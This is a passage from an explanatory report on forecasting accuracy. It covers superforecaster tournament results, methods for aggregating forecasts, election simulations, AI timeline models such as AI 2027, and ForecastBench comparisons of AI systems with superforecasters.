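The superforecasters also worked much harder than the others, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Because the project placed all 60 of them in elite teams, there is no way to tell how much talent, effort and working together each contributed to their second-year lead.

### What training and teamwork added

The effects of training and teamwork are easier to isolate, because the project assigned forecasters to each largely at random. The training took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to start from the frequency of comparable past events, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. Team members could share articles and criticise each other's reasoning on a website.

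The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

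Midway through the time a question was open, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8%. Teamwork without training lowered it by 18%, and the two together lowered it by 28%. The superforecasters' score was 51% lower than that of untrained people working alone. People chose which questions to answer, so some of these differences could come from easier questions, but the groups ranked in much the same order when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

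Teams were more accurate than people working alone, which was not certain in advance. People who work separately make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when their forecasts are averaged, whereas a team can talk itself into a shared mistake. In the first year, the project also tested people who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They were more accurate than people who saw nothing but less accurate than teams, which suggests that discussing the reasons for forecasts helped more than seeing the numbers.

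All the groups were fairly well calibrated, except when forecasters said early on that they were 100% certain. In the first fifth of the time a question was open, those forecasts were right only about 70% of the time. Superforecasters were better calibrated than the rest, but Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the superforecasters' accuracy to being better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

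Superforecasters could also make finer distinctions between probabilities, and the difference between their forecasts of 60% and 63% often reflected real knowledge. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding forecasts to seven equally spaced values, roughly as coarse as the verbal scale that US analysts use, worsened the scores of untrained individuals by 0.5% and those of superforecasters by 10.4%.

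### Accuracy at long lead times

In the best-known comparison across time horizons, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) repeats this comparison. The scores that Mellers and colleagues published in 2014 support a similar claim over shorter periods. Superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week of a question, about the same as the 0.24 to 0.26 that people working alone scored in the last week. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, according to that paper, so the superforecasters' lead over people working alone was equivalent to roughly three months of news. Their lead over ordinary teams was shorter, since those teams scored 0.16 in the last week, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.19 even in the middle weeks.

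In the same table, superforecasters averaged 0.07 on forecasts made in a question's last week, when the answer was often nearly settled. Their first-week score was more than three times as high. A single score can therefore mislead, as when *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives 0.07 as the level that superforecasters had reached by the end of the second year.

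*Superforecasters* (2021), published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, compares forecasts over a longer period. At every point up to 300 days before a question resolved, superforecasters had a smaller average error than users of the company's public forecasting site had at 30 days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this result, and questions that stay open for 300 days may differ in difficulty from those that close within a month. Still, the figures fit the tournament's pattern, in which much more skilled forecasters can be as accurate as less skilled ones are months later.

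These scores also help to estimate the limit on forecasting, because irreducible uncertainty cannot be much larger than the best average score anyone achieves on many questions. The superforecasters' first-week score was about 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale. Irreducible uncertainty at the start of a typical tournament question was therefore probably no more than about 0.125, which is half the 0.25 of a coin flip. It could have been lower, but we don't know by how much.

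### Why an average should be more extreme

The project submitted combined forecasts to IARPA, and a simple average was not the best way to combine them. Suppose an event starts out at even odds, and two analysts each find an independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, because neither analyst has taken the other's evidence into account.

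Extremising corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. The project converted each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds and raised it to a power a:

combined odds = (geometric mean of individual odds)ᵃ

With a = 2, the two analysts' 70% becomes 84%. If both had read the same article, the second forecast would add no evidence, and the right value would be a = 1. Real forecasters share some of their information, so the project estimated a from results. It also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters who had better records or put in more effort.

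The right adjustment depends on the base rate the forecasters started from. Suppose an event has a well-known base rate of 20%, and each of two independent pieces of evidence would alone raise an analyst's estimate to 30%. Together they justify an estimate of 42%, but extremising the 30% estimates with a = 2 gives 16%, because the formula pushes every number below 50% towards zero. An exponent estimated from many past questions can therefore improve the average score and still move a particular forecast in the wrong direction.

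Mellers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the method did better than the project's other ways of combining forecasts in all four years of the tournament, and that its daily forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. It beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by up to 60%. That figure may overstate the formula's contribution, because the control group consisted of different forecasters.

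### Bias, information and noise

Superforecasters might do better because they have more information, less bias (error in a consistent direction) or less noise (random variation in their judgments). *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure each. It explains them with a game in which a fair coin is tossed twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The expected Brier scores below, on the 0-to-1 scale, follow from that example.

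| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Thinks heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The well-informed forecaster gives each probability as often as the noisy one does, but only the well-informed forecaster's probabilities tend to be higher for events that happen than for events that don't.

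For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal that bears on the outcome, including signals nobody has seen yet. Call the total Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, Z, and the three quantities are

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

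Nobody observes Z or Z* directly, so the researchers estimate bias, information and noise from many people's forecasts and the outcomes, assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. They then calculate how much each one contributes to a difference in Brier score. Because the effect of removing noise depends on the current levels of bias and information, they change the three in every possible order and average the results.

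They applied this to forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved. Training, teamwork and selecting superforecasters improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. This was surprising for training, which the project had designed mainly to correct biases. Superforecasters also had less bias and better information, as Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* notes. Untrained people working alone tended to overestimate the chance that the status quo would change. Their estimated bias was 0.36 in the model's units, compared with −0.09 for superforecasters, who slightly underestimated the chance of change.

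The split depends on the model's assumptions, such as normally distributed signals, though simulations suggested that moderate departures from them do little harm. The model also counts memory lapses, attention to irrelevant news and imprecision in turning a hunch into a number all as "noise", without distinguishing between them.

### What machines can gain by cutting noise

A language model can answer the same question dozens of times without seeing its earlier answers, which a person can't easily do. Averaging those answers removes much of the noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied the same statistical model to ways of combining human forecasts in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, and found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. A machine could therefore copy the superforecasters' largest advantage, their lower noise, without knowing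 anything more about the world.

The coin game shows the limit of averaging. If 16 noisy forecasters each mistake a different unrelated toss for the first one, their average has an expected score of 0.191, down from 0.250. With a million forecasters, the score would be 0.188. Reaching 0.125 requires seeing the real first toss. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that all the runs share, and runs of a single model probably share many.

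Machines can improve in other ways too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a language model to forecast, rewarding each with a different scoring rule, and split the improvements in the same way. The version trained on the Brier score gained most from better use of information and little from lower noise. A version trained on a logarithmic score gained comparatively more from lower noise, and two other versions became noisier, which cancelled part of their gains. A forecasting system with little noise left has to improve by reducing bias or using information better, and if it is already well calibrated, mostly by using information better.

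### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

The tournament's most famous result is that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. If correct, this would be important evidence that information matters less than judgment. The figure began to circulate in November 2013, after David Ignatius published it in a Washington Post column. Mellers and colleagues repeated a version of it in 2019, crediting the result to "intelligent lay people" trained and organised by the project's methods.

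Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, traced the claim to a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. The study compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, where analysts traded on the probabilities of the same events. The analysts' market had an average error score of 0.23, while the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

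That best method combined forecasts from the project's thousands of ordinary survey participants with those of a few dozen superforecasters, then weighted and extremised the result. Good Judgment confirmed to Yagudin that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. The researchers picked the method after seeing the results, as the most accurate of about twenty, although several others came within 2% of it.

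The comparison also confounds the forecasters' skill with the method used to combine their forecasts. When the project's forecasters used their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Leech and Yagudin conclude that the weighting and extremising probably account for part of the gap. They also conclude that the analysts might have closed much of it if someone had combined their forecasts in the same way, but nobody has published a test of this.

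Other differences could favour either side. The project paid its participants, and some analysts may have traded on questions far from their specialty. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019) points out that the analysts in the market were a small, self-selected group who may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that well-combined forecasts from outsiders with public information can beat a market of insiders. It also hints that classified information was not a large advantage on these questions, because the analysts' market did not beat the outsiders' market. But few people traded in the analysts' market, so its prices may not have reflected what they knew.

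Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly little research on whether skilled generalists beat experts. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one comparison, which was unpublished, set a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%.

### What the superforecaster benchmark measures

The tournament needed questions that would resolve soon and without argument. When IARPA asked about a "significant" outbreak of bird flu in China, it defined significant as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Questions about whether a policy will work or what a leader intends can rarely be defined so precisely. The tournament therefore provides little evidence of how accurately superforecasters can answer them, or forecast events decades ahead.

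In the yes-or-no questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed, the status quo changed in only about a fifth of cases. Someone who knew that rate in advance and answered 20% every time would have scored 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale. Untrained people working alone scored 0.39 in the middle weeks of their questions. The two sets of questions are not identical, but the comparison suggests that someone using only a good base rate would have beaten many intelligent volunteers. The superforecasters scored 0.19, much better than anyone could have done with the base rate alone.

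Some events surprised even the best forecasters. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, equivalent to a constant forecast of 15%, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. The trained teams did worse because they had paid closer attention to the historical rate and the time remaining, which was sensible. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody knows how close forecasters are to the best accuracy possible.

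The benchmark also depends on which superforecaster forecast is used. A group's median is usually harder to beat than one superforecaster's forecast, and a weighted average that has been extremised (moved closer to 0% or 100%) is usually harder still. Comparisons with AI, including ForecastBench, often use the median. Taking the median removes much of the noise in individual judgments, so an AI system that matches it has probably outperformed most of the superforecasters in the group.

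## Simulating elections and AI timelines: many runs, few past cases

Election forecasters also run simulations, but they lack the trusted equations that weather forecasters have, and Americans elect a president only every four years. An election model therefore depends heavily on its builder's assumptions about how wrong the polls might be. Forecasters have even less evidence for predicting when AI will reach a new level of ability, because the event has never happened.

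### Turning polls into a chance of winning

US presidential candidates compete for electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins there. A typical model starts by averaging the recent polls in each state. Its builder then decides how far these averages might be from the results, and how much of that error the states share. To simulate one election, the computer draws a random national error that shifts every state and a separate random error for each state, then adds up the electoral votes to find the winner. As in any Monte Carlo estimate, a candidate's chance of winning is the share of runs that the candidate wins.

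Suppose a candidate must win three states and leads by 2 points in each, and polling errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lead is half a standard deviation, so the candidate has about a 69% chance of winning each state. The chance of winning all three depends on how strongly the errors are correlated across states.

| Polling errors in the three states | Wins all three | Wins at least one |
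|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 97% |
| Half of the variance shared | 46% | 89% |
| Fully shared | 69% | 69% |

If the errors are independent, the candidate's chance of winning all three states is 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.33. If the errors are fully shared, the candidate wins either all three states or none, so the chance is 0.69. More runs cannot show which assumption is right. Wrongly assuming independence can also make a candidate look too strong. A candidate who needs only one of the three states has about a 0.97 chance of winning if the errors are independent, but only 0.69 if they are fully shared.

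Forecasters who read much the same polls can therefore disagree widely. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists four forecasts from the morning of that election. FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance, The New York Times 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Clinton lost, so the first forecast scored 0.52 and the last 0.98.

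### Shared errors in the 2026 midterms

Polling errors were strongly correlated across races in the November 2026 congressional and state elections. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compares the polls with nearly complete results in 27 races for governor and US Senate. The polls understated the Democrat's margin in 26 of them, and by about 4 points on average across all 27. If each race had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the others, a result this lopsided would have had a chance of about one in 2.4 million.

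The same figures give a rough estimate of the shared national error, a uniform shift of 4.2 points. It accounts for about two thirds of the average squared error, and differences between races account for the rest. But a modeller can't safely assume that the error will split in the same proportions at the next election. Because all 27 races took place on the same day, they provide 27 readings of the local errors but only one of the national error.

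Past elections add only a few more measurements of polling error. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that polling averages have typically missed by about 2.8 points since 1998, and that the 2026 miss of 3.5 points was the fourth largest. The polls also underestimated Democrats overall for the first time since 2012. Morris mainly blames pollsters' models of who would turn out, especially those that relied most on past voting, but Pew Research Center considers it far too early to identify the cause.

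### How long it takes to identify a good forecaster

If a handful of elections is too few to estimate the shared error, it may also be too few to show which forecasters handle it well. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many elections this would take.

They first compared a forecaster who has a fixed chance of picking the winner with a pundit who tosses a coin. FiveThirtyEight had been right in three of four presidential elections. After one election, a forecaster with that 75% success rate has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit and a 12.5% chance of being behind. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs six elections, or 24 years.

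Next they compared forecasters in a hypothetical world where the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 89% every time needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who says 50%. Against someone who says 85%, it takes 2,588 years, because the expected scores of the last two forecasters differ by only 0.0016 (0.04²), a gap that luck can easily hide.

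Fifty state results might seem to provide fifty tests per election, but shared errors make many of them repeats. Suppose a forecaster's successes in any two states have a correlation of ρ within an election, and different elections are independent. After T elections in N states, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance of a single call. Adding states shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If ρ were 0.2, fifty states would be worth fewer than five independent results, and even results from thousands of counties could not raise the total above five.

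For a more realistic test, Grimmer and colleagues treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, including its correlations between states, as the exact truth and simulated 4,000 years of elections from it. No forecast could then be better than the model's own. Using Brier scores for each state, it still took 84 years of simulated elections to reliably tell that forecast apart from The Economist's, and 56 years to tell it apart from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast. Using the average error in electoral votes, The Economist's forecast was still indistinguishable from the perfect one after 4,000 years.

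These waiting times are probably too short, because real electorates change. But 95% is a demanding standard, and someone choosing between two forecasters today can reasonably prefer the one with the better record. Forecasts of vote shares also provide more information than forecasts of the winner, though so far they have done little to show which methods are better. In the four elections from 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the national vote share by 0.9 points on average. Forecasts based on a few facts such as economic growth, made weeks or months earlier, missed by 1.0.

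An AI forecaster would face the same shortage of past cases. It might build a better model of presidential elections than any person has, but confirming that from presidential results alone could take decades.

### Scoring the 2026 models

Each congressional election includes hundreds of races. G. Elliott Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, published an early comparison of forecasts in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026). The table gives the final chances of Democratic control according to two models that did well, two prediction markets and The Economist.

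| Forecaster | House | Senate | Brier score for the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% | 0.032 |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 0.043 |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| The Economist | 92–93% | 52% | 0.23 |

Democrats won both chambers, so the ranking follows how confident each forecaster was in a Democratic win. A partisan who gave Democrats a 100% chance would have outscored them all. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne outscored Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from the start of August. All those days share the same two results, one per chamber, so they don't count as 95 separate tests.

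Individual races are a better test. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026), Morris reports that the newspaper's scoring of individual races ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole campaign, though the markets were ahead in the final days. But the polls missed in the same direction nearly everywhere, so a model that leaned towards the Democrats gained in most races at once. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than the number of races suggests.

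The Economist did badly in 2026 because its model tries to predict which way the polls will miss, whereas most models assume that nobody can. It uses, among other things, the tendency of national polls to overstate support for whichever party is ahead, and then shifts every race by the same expected error. Dan Rosenheck, the magazine's data editor, explains in *A post mortem of our election model* that this made its forecasts unusually accurate in 2022. In 2026, however, the Democrats were on course for 260 House seats, one more than the top of the model's 95% range. Rosenheck attributes part of the miss to a late change in the national polls, which affected the model through a rule, drawn from earlier midterms, that the president's party does worse when more voters are undecided.

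### The AI 2027 timelines model

Elections repeat, but simulations of AI timelines forecast events that have never happened. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, along with a simulation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

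The simulation had two versions. One extended METR's trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The inputs to this version were the current time horizon, its doubling time and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other version estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for the remaining gaps between those tests and real work. Both allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Each run drew a value for every input from a range the authors considered plausible, and the dates from all the runs formed the forecast.

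The results of the time-horizon version depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve. Every doubling takes equally long in exponential growth, but in superexponential growth each takes less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, before counting any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

A simplified example shows how much the curve's shape matters. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months. Every later doubling also takes 5 months on the exponential curve, but on the superexponential curve each takes 10% less time than the one before.

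| Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

The superexponential doubling times, 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, never add up to more than 50 months, much as the series in Lorenz's argument about the weather has a finite sum. On that curve, any level of ability, however high, therefore arrives within 50 months. Yet after five doublings the two curves are less than 5 months apart, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. Data can establish the starting point and the recent pace, but the forecast for later doublings comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

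The pseudonymous blogger titotal examined both versions of the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of the criticism concerned this curve, which titotal considered unjustified. In the debate that followed, people compared simulations starting from a time horizon of 15 milliseconds with others starting from 4 hours. These starting points are about 20 doublings apart, but in the table above, going from 20 doublings to 40 delays the superexponential arrival by only 5 months. One of the model's authors replied that they would have thought superexponential growth much less likely if AI had started from such a low level.

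In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project acknowledged mistakes that titotal had found. The main correction would have moved its median date back by about 9 months, but it still argued that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Correcting the mistakes could not settle the disagreement about the curve, because too little of the curve had been observed.

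### How the forecasts changed in 2025 and 2026

The group replaced the model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the old model had, in large part because the group expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. That change of assumption moved the forecast several times further than correcting the main error titotal found would have. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

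In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that the time-horizon method had huge weaknesses. Nobody knew what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, and disagreements about superexponential growth led to vastly different predictions. They preferred a new measure, "uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so uplift would reach the required level in May 2028.

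This version depends less on the shape of the curve and more on the uplift from AI, which people can measure now, though the measurements differ. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave an average of 4, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

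The three authors also weighed other evidence, and their final medians for automated coding were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They shared a model and most of their evidence, but still differed by decades on how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would happen by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given this less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those futures, the median date for a "superhuman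 AI researcher", meaning one good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

Discarding simulated runs that don't fit new data is a standard way to learn from it, but here it leaves fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs. All come from the extreme end of a model whose typical run had been wrong. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly explain the error, so it is hard to say whether the remaining runs will be right about what comes next. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

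New data caused this revision, but most of the data came from one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%. He also warns that small differences in acceleration can greatly change the date.

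### What simulation still offers

Simulation makes it easier to give consistent probabilities. In the three-state example, suppose half of the variance in polling error is shared and the candidate loses the first state to report. In the simulated elections where that happens, the candidate wins the second state 47% of the time, down from 69% before the first result. Few people could work that out in their heads. A forecaster who estimates each probability separately may also give the candidate a higher chance of winning all three states than of winning one of them, which can't happen when both chances are counted from the same set of simulated elections.

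A published simulation also gives critics much more to test than an expert who just says "2027", because they can find the assumption they disagree with and change it. *The practical value of flawed models* did this with the AI 2027 code, setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero.

Changing one input at a time shows which disagreements matter. The dates below come from changing Kokotajlo's inputs in the August uplift calculation.

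| Change to the inputs | Date of automated coding |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 instead of 2 | April 2030 |

The required uplift barely changes the forecast date, but the plausible values for current uplift give dates that span two and a half years. A better study of how much AI speeds up programmers today would therefore narrow the forecast more than further argument about the required level. Every date in the table assumes that the growth stays exponential.

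## ForecastBench: AI systems compared with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main source for the claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters. The institute gives AI systems 500 questions every two weeks and scores their answers as events unfold. With so many questions, it can tell which of two forecasters is better sooner than it could from rare events such as presidential elections.

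Every ForecastBench question is about the future, so the answer cannot be in a system's training data. Tests on past events are less trustworthy because later information can leak into the system's search results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives this kind of reason for doubting an earlier claim that AI had matched superforecasters. The claim was based on a test in which an AI system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved.

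### How the benchmark works

Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates with figures from public sources. The sources include Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley record a month later, and another whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead.

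The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets such as Polymarket and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. One asked whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters give a single probability for each. The institute prepares the questions ten days before the deadline and records the crowd's probability that day. People usually call this probability the market price, even when no money is involved. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline.

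The institute keeps two main leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard covers language models without search tools or market prices. The institute compares AI with superforecasters on the Tournament leaderboard, where teams may use any method and can see market prices. The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score. New systems appear after 50 days, so that enough of their forecasts have resolved.

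A third, preliminary list covers only dataset questions, and early claims of parity relied on it. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this list. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

The human forecasts all date from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer 200 questions. The superforecasters had nine days and received a base payment of $1,000 each. They worked alone at first, then saw one another's forecasts and discussed them. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, and the institute uses their median forecast.

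### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The newest AI systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) found that question difficulty explained 62% of the variance in performance. The best system tested in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions that had resolved by mid-September 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.096 in 2024, but perhaps on easier questions.

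The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's score. For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline. If the price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% scores 0.36, and subtracting the difficulty gives an adjusted score of −0.13. A negative adjusted score means the forecast was more accurate than the market price.

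Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that splits each score into two parts and a remainder:

score = forecaster's typical error + question's difficulty + noise

ForecastBench uses older AI models to compare the superforecasters with newer systems. Suppose the superforecasters beat model A by 0.04 on the 2024 questions, and model B beats model A by 0.04 on later ones. The method then rates model B and the superforecasters as equal. This works only if model A forecasts equally well in both periods, but a model's knowledge goes out of date. The institute leaves a model out of the difficulty estimate starting a year after its training data ends, so comparing 2024 with 2026 requires a chain of several models, and each step can add error.

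Since March 2026 the institute has reported results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the superforecasters' result on market questions. Of those they answered in 2024, 57 had resolved by August 2026. Their average Brier score on these was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, which gives 0.0596 and an index of 75.6.

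In April the same superforecaster forecasts had an index of 80.3, because the average difficulty of the resolved questions had risen by 37%. Indexes from different months therefore can't be compared. Only the gap between two forecasters' indexes on the same day is informative.

### From a clear human lead to parity

The table shows how the gap closed. The first row gives raw Brier scores on shared questions, and the others give difficulty-adjusted scores.

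| Date of results | Superforecaster median | Best AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (2024) | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |
| September 2026 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.001 |

In the first round, the median public forecast came second with a score of 0.121, just ahead of the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude beat the public on dataset questions but lost to it on market questions, even though it could see the market prices. By October 2025, the public had fallen to 22nd place and GPT-4.5 was the best model. Bastani and colleagues calculated that the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match superforecasters in November 2026.

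The institute then invited outside teams to enter their own systems. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI, the maker of Grok, and the forecasting company Cassi AI were tied for second place. In March, the extrapolated date for AI systems to match superforecasters' Brier scores moved back to March 2027, with a 95% interval from February 2026 to January 2028.

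AI systems reached parity early in that interval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's report of 16 July 2026, Cassi's system ranked highest of those statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Its p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which are weaker evidence of parity because a somewhat less accurate forecaster could easily produce them.

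Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first named AI system to do so. In August it scored 76.6 on the index for those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, a difference of about 0.005 in Brier score. The institute considered its results more consistent with AI and superforecasters being equal than with AI being ahead.

The September figures come from the columnist Tim Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, which gives an overall index of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for the public. Language models without special adaptation scored just over 61, slightly below the public. The institute had promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. The comparison still uses human forecasts from July 2024.

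### Is the human baseline fair?

Within days, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier.

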